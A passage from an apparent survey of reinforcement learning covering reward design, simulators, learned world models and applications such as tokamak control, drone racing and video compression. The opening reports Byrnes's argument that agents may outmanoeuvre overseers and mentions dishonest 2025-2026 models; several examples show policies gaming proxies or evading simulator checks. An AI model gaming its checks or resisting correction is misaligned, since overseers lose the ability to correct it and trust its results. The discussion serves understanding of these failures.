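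Silver and Sutton expect an experienced agent to recognise when it is causing distress and adapt. Byrnes argues that an agent can recognise distress without caring about it. Someone who sees a queue for ice cream learns how to get ice cream, but has no reason to join unless they already want some. He thinks today's language models are often kind because they learned to imitate people, and that an agent trained almost entirely by reinforcement learning would not inherit this kindness.

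Byrnes thinks even a perfect reward would leave another problem, because a planning agent judges new plans with its learned value function, which may be wrong about situations the agent has never encountered. The reward can correct the error only after the agent has acted, which is too late if the action is irreversible.

The main disagreement is whether people will still be able to correct the agent when a fault appears. A stock-ordering system has no obvious way to resist its operators, so adjusting its reward in response to complaints is sensible. Byrnes makes a strong case that this reasoning does not extend to agents that can outmanoeuvre their overseers. His claim that every combination of measurements would be dangerous is less secure, because he supports it with examples rather than a proof. But Silver and Sutton don't specify a reward in enough detail to test whether it avoids this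 danger.

Byrnes thinks a solution probably exists, though nobody has found it. In the discussion below his reply, he expected AI companies to fix the dishonesty of their 2025 models very soon, without new ideas. The incidents of 2026 suggest that he was too optimistic, at least for some models.

### What the remedies cost

The depot could fix the hack in the earlier example by counting cancelled trips as late. The agent might then keep buses on time by sending them past crowded stops without picking anyone up. Patching one exploit can leave others open, and someone has to notice each one.

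A **constraint**, such as a minimum number of trips a day, rules out known bad outcomes without assigning them a numerical penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that using constraints moves the difficulty from writing a reward to writing the constraints. A strict minimum might also force the depot to run buses through a dangerous snowstorm.

Several measures are harder to game at once than one, but someone has to decide how much each matters. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, larger networks lowered the true reward for one of the four proxies that only had the wrong weights, and for four of the five that measured a different quantity or covered too small an area. Nine proxies are weak evidence, but the results suggest that choosing the right things to measure may matter more than perfecting the weights. The depot could also keep one measure, such as passenger complaints, out of the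 reward and use it to check the others. The agent would then learn nothing from that measure.

With **learned preferences**, people compare examples of behaviour and a neural network learns to predict their choices. This helps when people can recognise good behaviour but can't write a formula for it. The comparisons take human time, and the network's predictions may fail on behaviour unlike the examples. In Laidlaw and colleagues' chatbot experiment, optimising a learned reward without a penalty reduced the "true" score from 16.4 to 9.2. That score came from a larger learned reward, which they found an agent could also hack with enough optimisation.

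*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) combines the two approaches by using human feedback to correct an existing proxy. Under the assumptions of its main theorem, optimising the repaired proxy can't produce a policy worse than the reference policy. This guarantee is useful if the reference policy is good, but it doesn't ensure that the new policy is any better.

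Limiting how far an agent can depart from known behaviour rules out good strategies that nobody has tried, as the pandemic result suggests. Shortening the planning horizon has a similar drawback. An agent that maximises fitness only over the next hour has less reason to make elaborate plans against its user, but it also can't plan a year of training.

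## Simulators and the gap between simulation and reality

Even with a good reward, a policy that learns by trial and error needs somewhere to make mistakes, usually a simulator. A bus depot's simulator might simulate engine wear at the rates found in the repair logs, so that a policy could manage thousands of simulated fleets overnight. Replaying past records, as Alibaba did with customer demand, can mislead in an auction because rival bidders may react to the policy's bids. The *simulation-to-reality gap* is the loss of performance when a policy trained in simulation is used on the real system.

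A simulator has to be fast, because learning takes many attempts. It has to restart on demand, ideally from any situation, including rare and dangerous ones. It also has to be accurate in the situations the policy will reach, which is different from being accurate on average.

Suppose a simulator covers 1,000 situations and is right about 990 of them. On average it is 99% accurate. But if its errors make the other ten situations look profitable, training will steer the policy towards them, and the policy may end up spending most of its time there. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) includes a formula for this effect. For a fixed policy, the difference between its simulated value and its real value is

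γ · Σ d(s, a) · e(s, a)

Here d(s, a) is how often the policy takes action a in state s, with later visits given less weight, and e(s, a) is the simulator's error in predicting the value of the next state. Errors for state-action pairs that the policy never visits drop out of the sum. A depot that always replaces worn engines can therefore use a simulator that predicts poorly how worn engines age, but that simulator would be unsuitable if the depot's managers were considering keeping worn engines in service.

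### How much practice a simulator provides

In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) trained a policy to fly a racing drone called Swift, using 100 simulated drones in parallel. The policy practised for 100 million steps, which took 50 minutes on one workstation. The real drone's motion estimates arrive 100 times a second. If each simulated step also represented a hundredth of a second, the policy got 11.6 days of flying practice at over 300 times normal speed.

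On a real drone, the resets would take longer than the flying. Each simulated flight lasted at most 1,500 steps, so training needed at least 66,667 flights. If a technician took five minutes to change the battery and return the drone to its starting point, the resets alone would take about 231 days. An untrained policy would also crash often, and a real drone would need repairs that a simulated one does not.

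### The simulation lemma

The *simulation lemma* is a standard result that limits how wrong a simulator's values can be, given the size of its errors about what happens next. In the version that Rawat uses,

largest error in optimal value ≤ γ · Rmax / (1 − γ)² · ε

where γ is the discount factor, Rmax is the largest reward in one period, and ε is the largest transition error. To find ε, take each state and action, add up the differences between the simulated and real probabilities of every possible next state, and pick the worst total. If a low-mileage engine really has a 50% chance of wearing out and the simulator uses 55%, the probabilities of wearing out and of not wearing out are each off by 0.05, so ε is 0.1.

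The factor 1 / (1 − γ) appears twice because the simulator can be wrong in every period, and each mistake can affect everything that follows. When Rmax is 1, the transition error ε is multiplied by 0.9 / 0.01 = 90 at γ = 0.9 and by 0.99 / 0.0001 = 9,900 at γ = 0.99. To guarantee that values are off by no more than 1, ε has to be below about 0.011 at γ = 0.9 and 0.0001 at γ = 0.99.

That comparison slightly exaggerates the difference, because the values can be ten times larger at γ = 0.99. As a share of the largest possible value, the limit rises from 9ε to 99ε. To keep the same limit while looking about ten times further ahead, the simulator must therefore be about eleven times as accurate. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that errors in the simulated rewards do less damage than errors in the transitions.

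The lemma describes a worst case, and actual errors are often far smaller. With the 55% estimate, the value of a low-mileage engine comes out at 5.03 instead of 5.34. That is an error of 0.31, where the lemma allows 9. Rawat estimated the engine's transition probabilities from samples of different sizes, 200 times for each size, and found a similar gap throughout:

| Samples per state and action | Average transition error | Average limit from the lemma | Average error in value |
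|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.156 | 14.0 | 0.50 |
| 500 | 0.036 | 3.2 | 0.11 |
| 5,000 | 0.011 | 1.0 | 0.04 |

With 25 samples the limit is useless, since no engine in this example can be worth more than 10. Every estimated model still led to the right policy, because replacing worn engines and keeping the others is best no matter how quickly low-mileage engines wear out. In a problem where the best policy depends more on the estimates, an error of the same size could change the decision.

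Lobel and Parr (2024) explain in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* why the standard limit is so loose. The proof of the standard limit lets the simulator misplace a new share of the probability at every step, so the total eventually passes 100%. Lobel and Parr tracked how much probability was still in the right place, and derived a limit that nobody can improve without further assumptions. With γ = 0.99, rewards between 0 and 1, and ε = 0.1, their limit is 83. The standard limit, which is half of Rawat's for rewards in this range, is 495, although no policy can earn more than 100.

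Even the better limit allows large errors on long tasks. A simulator with a 5% chance of error at each step has probably made one by the fourteenth step. The best policy in the simulator can also fall short of the best real policy by up to twice the simulator's error in estimating a policy's value.

### Varying the simulator and correcting it

Engineers can make a policy less sensitive to a simulator's errors by varying the simulator during training. In *parameter randomization*, also known as domain randomization, the simulator draws its uncertain quantities at random at the start of each run. The depot's simulator might draw a wear-out chance between 40% and 60% each time. The policy isn't given the value, so it has to do reasonably well across the whole range. This helps only if the range includes the true value and the engineers vary the right quantities. If the range is too wide, the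 policy may become so cautious that it performs poorly everywhere.

Alternatively, engineers can correct the simulator. They run a policy on the real system, measure how the results differ from the simulator's predictions, add those differences to the simulator and train again. A few real trials may be enough, but they correct the simulator only for situations that came up in those trials.

### Plasma in a tokamak

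A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold plasma hot enough for nuclear fusion. Engineers normally control the plasma with several controllers, which take considerable work to redesign for each new plasma shape. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) replaced these controllers with a single neural network on TCV, a research tokamak in Switzerland. The network set the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second.

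Simulating plasma is slow, so the team ran 5,000 copies of the simulator in parallel, usually for one to three days. A single copy would have needed 14 to 41 years. Records of past experiments could not replace the simulator, because there were few or none for plasma shapes that nobody had tried.

The team varied the plasma's electrical resistance, pressure and current profile within ranges taken from real experiments, and added the sensor noise and delays measured on the machine. They ended a run with a large penalty whenever the policy entered conditions that they knew the simulator represented badly. On the real machine, a coil's power supply could stick at zero when the current changed direction, so the team penalised currents close to zero, and the policy learned to raise the voltage when it reversed a current.

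Degrave and colleagues then ran the policies on the real machine without further training. A conventional controller formed the plasma and handed over control after a fraction of a second. In the basic test, the typical error was 0.62 kiloamperes in the plasma's current, against a target of 5, and 0.75 centimetres in its shape, against a target of 2. Another policy held two separate plasmas in the vessel for a fifth of a second. The team thought existing methods could probably have done this, but only with a great deal of work. The results are therefore better evidence that learning saves design effort than that it makes plasma control more precise.

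The policies did not plan, either in training or in use. The network had 50 microseconds for each decision, which would have left very little time for a search.

Later projects have extended the method to other machines. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) describes training a controller for an American tokamak with varied temperatures and starting currents, and reports that control became less precise outside the training range. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (2026) reports that a learned policy kept the plasma stable on a real machine over multiple experiments. The policy's developers had rebuilt their simulator from records of earlier experiments.

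Other recent results come only from simulations. *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a policy for a machine the size of ITER, the international fusion reactor under construction in France. *Dynamics-Informed Adaptive Offline RL for Real-Time Tokamak Plasma Control* (2026) addresses the difference between the data available after an experiment and during it. Physicists can carefully reconstruct the state of the plasma afterward, but a controller has to use rougher readings in real time. These readings would be unlike the training data of a policy trained on the reconstructions, so the method converts the reconstructions into approximate sensor readings for training.

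### Drones against champions

Swift's designers corrected their simulator instead of randomizing the drone's dynamics. They used an early version of the policy to fly the drone around the real track three times, for about 50 seconds in total, while external cameras recorded the drone's exact position. They compared these recordings with the drone's own position estimates and with the simulated physics. The errors in the estimates varied randomly, so the team added similar random errors to the simulator. The errors in the physics were mostly repeatable, so the team added a correction based on the most similar recorded moments. They then trained the policy for another 20 million steps. A second round of corrections changed its lap time by only about 0.02 seconds.

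Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions, beating each of them in most of their races, and set the fastest time by half a second. It lost four races by hitting the opponent, four by hitting a gate, and two by being slower. It had no information about its opponent's position, so it flew just as aggressively when it was comfortably ahead. Swift did not plan in training or in flight.

Kaufmann and colleagues also compared Swift in simulation with a policy trained in a simplified simulator, a policy trained with randomization, and a planner that calculated the fastest path in advance and followed it with model predictive control. All of them completed the course in the simplified simulator, where the planner was fastest. When the team added realistic sensor errors, realistic aerodynamics or both, Swift still finished every time, but none of the alternatives completed a lap.

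Swift's designers acknowledge that the comparison favoured Swift, because only Swift had learned from real flights. When they gave the three alternatives the same data on sensor errors, all of them improved, but Swift was still the only one that finished reliably. Randomization can also work, as it did on the tokamak, where the team had measured the ranges on the real machine. In both projects, a modest amount of real data seems to have mattered more than the choice between varying the simulator and correcting it.

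Swift had also practised on the track where it raced, and could fail if the surroundings looked different. A competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 was a harder test because the organisers supplied both the drones and the course. *MonoRace* (2026) describes the winning system, from Delft University of Technology, which had to navigate with one forward-facing camera and a motion sensor. DeGeurin (2026) reports in *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record* that the system beat three human former world champions.

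According to a Chinese news report, *荷兰一款AI控制无人机时速达百公里* (张, 2026), MonoRace reached 100 kilometres an hour and beat every other autonomous team. Its small neural network, trained by reinforcement learning, sends 500 commands a second directly to the motors, with no separate planning step in flight. By contrast, *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) presents an approach to the same competition that takes the camera's view into account when planning the drone's path. Brejlová, in *Z tisíců týmů až mezi deset nejlepších*, describes an American race with similar rules. Every team gets the same drone, with one camera and no GPS or laser scanner, so no team can win through better hardware.

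### Balloons in the stratosphere

A balloon can steer only by rising or sinking until it finds a wind blowing in a useful direction. Loon, a company owned by Alphabet, needed its balloons to stay near particular places to provide internet access there. Forecasts of high-altitude winds are often wrong, and measurements are sparse.

Bellemare, Candido and colleagues (2020), in *Autonomous navigation of stratospheric balloons using reinforcement learning*, trained a controller in a simulator based on historical wind data. They added random disturbances to the winds, so the controller had to cope with weather that differed from the records. This randomizes the surroundings instead of the machine. In flight, the controller used estimates of the winds and their uncertainty to choose whether to rise, sink or stay. It did not plan ahead by searching through possible routes.

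In a 39-day controlled experiment over the Pacific Ocean, the learned controller for Loon's balloons did better than Loon's previous algorithm. This is stronger evidence than the tokamak tests in one respect, because it compares the learned controller with the existing one on the real task. It is weak evidence of long-term performance, since Alphabet closed Loon in 2021.

### Walking robots and robots that handle objects

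According to Tang and colleagues, the main gap between simulation and reality for early four-legged walking robots was in the robot's mechanics. Researchers narrowed it by measuring how the real motors responded and by randomizing the simulated dynamics. Some also varied the shape of the body, which produced policies that could control robots they had never trained on. Others left the fine control to a conventional controller, which compensated for some of the differences between the simulator and the real robot.

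A walking robot can't directly observe how slippery or soft the ground is, so researchers often train one policy with full information about the simulated ground, then train another to imitate it using only realistic sensor readings. Learned policies also tend to struggle where there are few safe places to step. In one project, a conventional planner chose the footholds and the policy learned to follow them, which made the robot's steps more accurate. As of 2024, researchers had tested learned jumping and recovery from falls only on flat surfaces.

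Handling objects is harder to simulate than walking. Engineers can measure a walking robot's body once and reuse the results, but every new object has its own shape, weight and friction. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) notes that these properties are often uncertain, and that cables, packaging and tools bend in ways that simple models can't fully capture. A small error about friction may also matter more when handling objects, because a walking robot can recover from a slight slip on its next step, but a gripper that lets a cup slip out has dropped it.

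World Labs, which acquired the robot-simulation company SceniX in July 2026, wants to build simulators from real scenes. Its system records a robot, the robot's surroundings, the objects and demonstrations of the task, and reconstructs them as an interactive simulation. It then produces thousands of versions by varying the lighting, clutter, physics and camera position. To check a reconstruction, the company can run the same sequence of actions in simulation and on the real robot, and compare how the objects move. It did this for a robot packing a box with two arms.

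World Labs reports that robots learned complex handling tasks with "zero real-world training data" and then worked reliably for hours. The phrase describes only the policy's training, since the simulator is built from real recordings. World Labs also reports that its simulations predicted which policies would do better on real robots and where they would fail. If other laboratories can reproduce this, predicting performance in simulation may be as valuable as training there, because testing on hardware is slow. For now, the evidence comes from a company with a commercial interest in the method.

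The robotics researcher Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, is also confident that building simulators from real scenes will prove the best approach. Robots currently learn mostly by imitating people, which leaves them unreliable, and Vedder thinks it is impractical for people to keep correcting them on every new task. He expects reinforcement learning in simulation to make robots reliable, as reinforcement learning did for language models in mathematics and coding. He favours traditional simulators, whereas World Labs generates parts of its scenes with a learned world model. His view is a forecast, and mathematics is an easier case because a computer can check an answer without simulating physical effects such as friction.

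### Policies that rely on a flaw in the simulator

In most of the losses described so far, a policy trained in simulation works somewhat less well in reality. A more dangerous failure occurs when a policy's whole strategy depends on an artefact, a feature of the simulator that the real system does not share. Suppose the depot's simulator checks for overheating once an hour. A policy could learn to run engines far too hot for 50 minutes and ease off before each check. The engines would pass every check in the simulator but burn out in reality, even if the managers' objective was sound.

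Further testing in the same simulator won't expose the problem, because every test contains the same flaw. A million simulated hours without a breakdown would only make the managers more confident. As with faulty proxies, a more capable learner is more likely to find the flaw. Degrave and colleagues, for example, thought that a network with memory might remove some small, persistent errors in their plasma control, but warned that it could overspecialise to the simulator and stop working on the real machine.

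A simulator may match reality for the behaviour that engineers used to check it, such as human demonstrations, but not for the unusual behaviour that emerges during training. A good match therefore offers only limited reassurance, as does a proxy's correlation with the true objective.

Engineers can penalise conditions in which they distrust the simulator, as the tokamak team did, but this works only for flaws they already know about. Randomisation can remove some of the flaws they don't know about. If the depot's simulator checked temperatures at unpredictable times, easing off before the check would no longer work. Testing in a second, separately built simulator also helps because it is less likely to contain the same mistake.

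The policy then needs short trials on the real system, where engineers compare the results with the simulator's predictions. A large mismatch is a warning even if nothing has broken. *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning* recommends testing in stages on real plasma and suggests using the simulator to choose which operating conditions to try first. For instance, when two conditions look equally well controlled, the simulator can still show how close each part of the machine would come to its limit.

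## Models learned from data and the errors planning exploits

Sometimes nobody can write an adequate simulator. Engineers understand how air and water carry heat, but not exactly how cold air circulates around the racks of one server floor. A depot's engines wear out at a rate that depends on the local hills and drivers. In other cases, such as video compression, a program can run the real process, but not fast enough to try hundreds of options before each decision. The alternative is to fit a model to data, which is called a *learned model* or world model.

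An agent can also learn by trial and error without a model, but that usually takes many more trials. A learned model is most useful when there is enough data to fit it but too little to learn a good policy without it.

### How small errors grow

Most learned models predict one step ahead, so to look further, a planner feeds each prediction back into the model. Suppose a depot's model predicts an engine's temperature one minute ahead, and each prediction is half a degree too low. If the errors add up, the forecast is 5 degrees too low after ten minutes and 15 degrees too low after thirty. But if a hotter engine also heats up faster, so that existing errors grow by 10% a minute, the forecast is 8 degrees too low after ten minutes and 82 after thirty. If a thermostat instead shrinks existing errors by 10% a minute, the error never exceeds 5 degrees. How far ahead a model is useful therefore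 depends on the system as well as the model's accuracy, and it can be much further than the worst case in the simulation lemma suggests.

Long predictions can also go wrong because a model trained one step at a time gets only real measurements as input during training, but then has to predict from its own slightly wrong outputs, which may be unlike anything in its training data. Developers can train it on its own outputs to make it more robust. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, tested this with simulated robot arms. Training over five steps instead of one doubled how far ahead their best model could reliably identify good actions, from five steps to ten. Training over twenty steps brought no further gain.

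### Why a planner picks the wrong errors

A planner chooses the action with the highest predicted value. An action can rank highest because it is good or because the model overestimates its value, so the chosen action's value is more likely than most to be overestimated.

Suppose a depot compares 100 untried maintenance schedules, each with a true value of 0. The model's prediction errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On average, the best-looking schedule has a predicted value of about 2.5. The planner picks it, and the depot gets 0. The best predicted value would average about 1.5 with 10 schedules and about 3.2 with 1,000, so a wider search increases the gap between predicted and actual value.

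If the planner can also choose the depot's existing schedule, which is known to be worth 1, it will keep that schedule only if none of the 100 errors exceeds 1. The chance of that is about one in 30 million, so the planner will almost certainly replace a good schedule with a worthless one, even though the model has no overall bias.

Real errors are rarely independent. A model that overestimates one schedule probably overestimates similar ones too, so 100 similar schedules offer fewer chances of an extreme error than 100 unrelated ones. But models tend to be least accurate where data are scarce, so the actions they overestimate most are likely to be unfamiliar ones, which may be dangerous in a physical system.

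### Predicting everything or only what matters

A model's average accuracy is a poor guide to how well a planner will perform with it. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) trained 1,000 models of a pole balanced on a cart and 2,400 of a simulated running robot, then used each one for model predictive control. More accurate models tended to yield more reward when accuracy was measured on data from expert control, but there was no clear trend when it was measured across the full range of situations.

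They also used a search program to alter one of the pole-balancing models so that the controller would do worse while the predictions fit the data at least as well. The program adjusted only the last layer of the neural network, about 1% of its parameters. The controller's reward fell from 176 to 98, but the fit improved slightly, so a standard accuracy test would have rated the altered model higher.

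Lambert and colleagues had some success giving more weight to data near the best known path. This helped when data were limited, but it requires knowing a good path in advance. Data from too close to the path also made the controller worse, because the model was then unreliable after small deviations. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023) classified the many other remedies proposed by then in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, but still considered the best way to train a model an open question.

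MuZero models only what affects rewards and decisions, so its model depends on the chosen reward. If a depot's managers later decide to include stranded passengers in the reward, a model trained to predict earnings may contain no information about those passengers. MuZero's hidden state also need not correspond to anything an engineer can measure, which makes errors harder to spot.

Value-focused training can also fail when the model makes random predictions, as a model of a randomly failing engine might. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) proves that the usual training methods are *uncalibrated* for such models, meaning that even with unlimited data, the model with the lowest training error can be wrong.

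The bus engine example shows why. Suppose low-mileage engines wear out in 40% of periods, and the model can predict only "low mileage" or "high mileage". Training samples a prediction from the model and penalises it if its value differs from the recorded outcome's value. A correct model predicts wear 40% of the time, but not always in the periods when wear occurs, so it disagrees with the record in 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of cases. A model that never predicts wear disagrees in only 40%, so training selects it. A planner using that model would value a low-mileage engine at 10, although it is worth about 6.

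Voelcker and colleagues correct this by drawing at least two predictions, estimating the variance of their values, and subtracting it from the penalty. In the engine example, this lowers the correct model's penalty from 0.48 to 0.24 and leaves the other model's at 0.40, so training now selects the correct model. MuZero's method of learning values has another bias with random models, even if the model is perfect, so Voelcker and colleagues recommend learning values separately by a standard method.

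The original MuZero avoids these problems because its model is deterministic. Voelcker and colleagues proved that a deterministic model can be enough for one-step predictions even in a stochastic environment, because it can predict a single hidden state with the correct average value. But in their experiments, stochastic models sometimes performed better.

### Keeping the planner away from the errors

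**Short predictions** give errors less time to grow, but the planner then needs a good estimate of what happens after they end. Alrasheed and colleagues tested a planner that looked five steps ahead and chose the actions that would bring the arm and objects closest to a target. They replaced its learned model with the simulator itself, which made no errors. The planner then succeeded 92% of the time when the target was five steps away, but only 41% of the time when it was twenty steps away. With the learned model, success at twenty steps was almost the same, at 40%. The planner failed because it judged progress by distance. A robot may have to move its gripper away from the target to get into position for a grasp, and a planner that looks only a few steps ahead counts that move as lost progress.

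**Frequent replanning** keeps errors from accumulating, but it does not correct the model. If the depot's model wrongly predicts that engines cool down with the fan off, a controller that replans every minute may turn the fan off each time. In Alrasheed and colleagues' tests with distant goals, replanning raised success from 23% to 30%. Planning all the way to the goal raised it to 47%, and giving the planner nearby intermediate goals from an expert demonstration raised it to 76%.

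**A group of models**, or ensemble, can show where predictions are unreliable. Developers train several models with different random starting points or samples of the data. The models' predictions are usually similar in familiar situations and spread out in unfamiliar ones, so the planner can subtract a penalty based on the spread. Suppose the spread for each untried maintenance schedule matches the true standard deviation of the prediction error, which is 1, and the planner subtracts twice the spread. The highest-scoring untried schedule then scores about 0.5 on average instead of 2.5, and the planner keeps the existing schedule about 87% of the time.

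However, models trained on the same records can make the same mistake, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. The penalty also discourages the planner from trying anything new, including real improvements. Lambert and colleagues found that on the pole-balancing task, neither single models nor ensembles reached full performance if they predicted only one outcome, while models that also predicted their own uncertainty did better.

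### MuZero and YouTube's video compression

YouTube compresses much of its video in a format called VP9. For each frame, the encoder chooses a number from 0 to 255 that sets how heavily to compress it. Lower numbers preserve more detail but use more bits. In *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*, Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues (2022) trained MuZero-RC, the version of MuZero mentioned earlier, to choose these numbers to get the best quality for the whole video without exceeding a target bitrate, or number of bits per second. Bits used on a person talking in the first half are not available for a sports highlight in the second. The encoder also builds some frames from others, so preserving one frame well can improve many later ones.

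The usual way to enforce such a limit is to subtract a penalty for exceeding it. But the right penalty differs between videos and targets, and the team found this method hard to tune and got poor results. Instead, they made MuZero-RC compete against its own past results. For each video and target, the program keeps a running average of its earlier quality and of how far it exceeded the target. A new attempt earns +1 if it beats this record and −1 if it does worse, with bitrate taking priority over quality. If the target is 512 kilobits per second and past attempts averaged 530, an attempt at 520 earns +1 whatever its quality. Once the average is below 512, a new attempt earns +1 only if it stays within the target and improves the quality.

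In training, MuZero-RC ran 200 simulations with its learned model before each choice. The team found it crucial to train the model to predict other measurements of the encoding as well as values and choices, which suggests that a purely value-focused model can leave out too much. In the final tests, they switched off the search to save time, and the network picked the number it rated most probable.

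On 3,062 five-second clips, MuZero-RC used 4.72% fewer bits than the encoder's standard method at the same quality, measured by comparing pixels. A variant also rewarded for saving bits when it couldn't improve quality used 6.28% fewer by the same measure. On VMAF, a measure of how good a video looks to people, the savings were only 0.53% and 1.88%. The pixel measure was a proxy objective, and most of the gain did not carry over to the measure closer to what viewers want.

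MuZero-RC exceeded the bitrate target in 20% of test cases and the variant did so in 16%, compared with 64% for the standard method. Going slightly over is acceptable for a video service, but the same training method would be unsuitable for a limit that a system must never break.

DeepMind's *MuZero's first step from research into the real world* (2022) reported an average saving of 4% on a portion of YouTube's live traffic. The live and offline figures cover different videos, so the difference between them doesn't show how much performance fell in use. Fortune (2022) quoted Zhernov as saying the system was active on most, but not all, of YouTube's videos. Google DeepMind (2023) later extended the work to how the encoder groups frames and which ones it uses as references.

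### Cooling a Google data centre

MuZero-RC's designers could train it on as many videos as they wanted, but it had little time for each decision. *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues, 2018) describes a controller that had only hours of data to learn from but 30 seconds for each decision. This project was separate from the cooling controller for commercial buildings mentioned earlier. The data center controller adjusted dozens of air-handling units on a server floor, each with a fan and a water valve, to try to keep the air near a target temperature and pressure while using as little power and water as possible.

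The program started with a model that predicted no change. For three hours, it varied the fans and valves at random, keeping them within a range that past operation had shown to be safe and limiting the size of each change. It then fitted a linear model to these data. This model predicted each reading as a weighted sum of recent nearby readings and settings. The controller used it for model predictive control, making a new plan every 30 seconds rather than following a separately trained policy.

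The team also fitted a model to a week of ordinary operating records, 56 times as much data as the three hours of exploration had produced. Under comparable conditions, control cost 118 units with that model and 110 with the model from exploration. The old controllers had kept the floor so steady that their records contained little information about the effects of other settings. Control cost 140 units with a third model, fitted to three hours in which the program always applied the settings that looked best so far. Any planner that learns as it goes risks the same problem, because always choosing the apparent best can leave the model's mistakes uncorrected.

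The new system cut costs by about 6% compared with the existing controllers when it regulated the same temperature as they did, and by about 9% when it directly regulated the temperature of the air reaching the servers. The old controllers were still cheaper when the water was cool and the servers were lightly loaded. Lazic and colleagues described the 9% as a potential saving because each test lasted only about a day.

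They thought a neural network might predict better but would probably need more data and be harder to plan with. The simple model may also have helped because its purely linear effects and the narrow range of permitted settings left the planner few places to find a large overestimate.

### Robots that plan with learned models

Researchers hope that models trained on large amounts of video will let robots plan tasks they have never practised. Meta's *V-JEPA 2* is an influential example. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), it first learned from more than a million hours of internet video. Its developers then used less than 62 hours of robot recordings to teach it the effects of a robot arm's actions.

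In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), a robot receives a picture of the goal. The program converts this picture and the current camera view into lists of numbers, and the model predicts how an action would change the current list. The planner samples 800 actions, concentrates on those whose predicted lists are closest to the goal's list, and repeats this ten times. The robot then carries out one action and plans again. Each decision took 16 seconds. With Cosmos, a model that generates video, each decision took four minutes, and the robot never picked up an object and put it in the right place.

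Several successors appeared in late 2026. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained much larger models on data from 12 types of robot. *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* (2026) replaces the distance between lists with a learned score. *Recursive Self-Models for Efficient and Long-Horizon JEPA Planning* (2026) describes a robot that practises to learn which intermediate goals it can reach. All of these systems plan while in use.

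| Work | Help given to the robot | Success on real robots |
|---|---|---|
| *V-JEPA 2* | Goal image, plus two intermediate images for pick-and-place | Grasping: 65% for a cup, 25% for a box. Pick-and-place: 80% and 65% |
| Zholus and colleagues, largest model | One goal image | Grasping 67%, lifting 50%, pick-and-place 27% |
| *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* | One goal image, and 200 recordings from the same arm | 85 of 100 trials on five tasks |
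| *Recursive Self-Models for Efficient and Long-Horizon JEPA Planning* | Goal images, 180 demonstrations and 360 practice runs | 64 of 120 trials on six tasks |

These figures can't be used to rank the systems, because the tasks and the amount of help differ. For example, the drop in pick-and-place from 80% to 27% is partly due to the loss of the intermediate images. Comparisons within each project are more informative. The system using the learned score succeeded in 85 trials, compared with 60 for a distance-based baseline, which fits Alrasheed and colleagues' view that distance is a poor measure of progress. The robot that practised had completed only 26 of its 120 trials beforehand. When a cup blocked a drawer, it learned to move the cup first and succeeded in 12 of 20 trials, while a planner based on V-JEPA 2 succeeded in 3.

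Zholus and colleagues also found that prediction error, measured over nine steps with the same measure that the planner minimised, reliably indicated how well a model would work for planning. This seems to contradict Lambert and colleagues, but they tested one-step predictions. When Zholus and colleagues trained their models to predict only two steps ahead, the relationship between error and planning performance was weak on a task that required reaching around an obstacle, and smaller models often beat larger ones. Training over ten steps made the relationship much stronger. Prediction accuracy seems to be a useful test when it covers the same number of steps and the same quantities as the planning, and misleading otherwise.

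### Whether robots should plan in use

Dreamer agents use a world model only in training. A policy practises inside the model, then acts without searching. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) presents Dreamer 4, the first agent to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft after learning only from recorded play. Its developers acknowledge that the model has a short memory and predicts the player's inventory imprecisely. A policy can learn to exploit such flaws, as it can with a simulator, and results in a game don't show how often this would happen on a robot.

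*Fast-WAM* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested the question directly with robot policies that learn to predict video as well as actions. Many such systems generate a video of the future before they act. On a simulated two-armed benchmark, versions that did this succeeded in 90.6% and 91.3% of trials, and a version that skipped it succeeded in 91.8%. Without video prediction in training, success fell to 83.8%. On a real towel-folding task, leaving video prediction out of training reduced success to 10%. Generating video before acting made little difference to success on that task and could increase the delay from 190 to 810 milliseconds, although the version with the longest delay had the highest success rate.

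This is good evidence that much of the benefit comes from training, but weaker evidence against planning, because these systems generate one future and act on it, while a planner compares several. Alrasheed and colleagues had a policy propose eight actions and used a world model to choose among them, which raised success from 65% to 77% on 16 simulated tasks. Choosing only among a policy's proposals also keeps the planner away from strange actions whose values the model might overestimate.

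Adding candidates doesn't always help. *Beyond Visual Quality* (2026) separates the chance that at least one candidate is better from how well the model's scores identify it. *World-Coherent Decoding* (2026) reports that more candidates improved success only with a reliable way to choose among them, as the example of the 100 schedules suggests.

Planning is probably more useful for a robot that receives a new goal image for an unpractised task, if a delay of a second or more is acceptable, than for one that folds the same towels all day and has 60 hours of demonstrations to learn from. In the towel-folding case, the benefit is unlikely to justify the delay.

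A robot that predicts the future while acting can also check its predictions against what happens. *World-Coherent Decoding* found that an early mismatch between the predicted and actual scene was associated with later failure. *When to Trust Imagination* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used such mismatches to decide when a robot should replan. Across six real tasks, average success rose by 9.17% compared with replanning at fixed intervals, and the robot needed 74% fewer planning calls. This check detects an error only after the robot has started to act on it, so it best suits tasks where the first wrong movement does no lasting harm.

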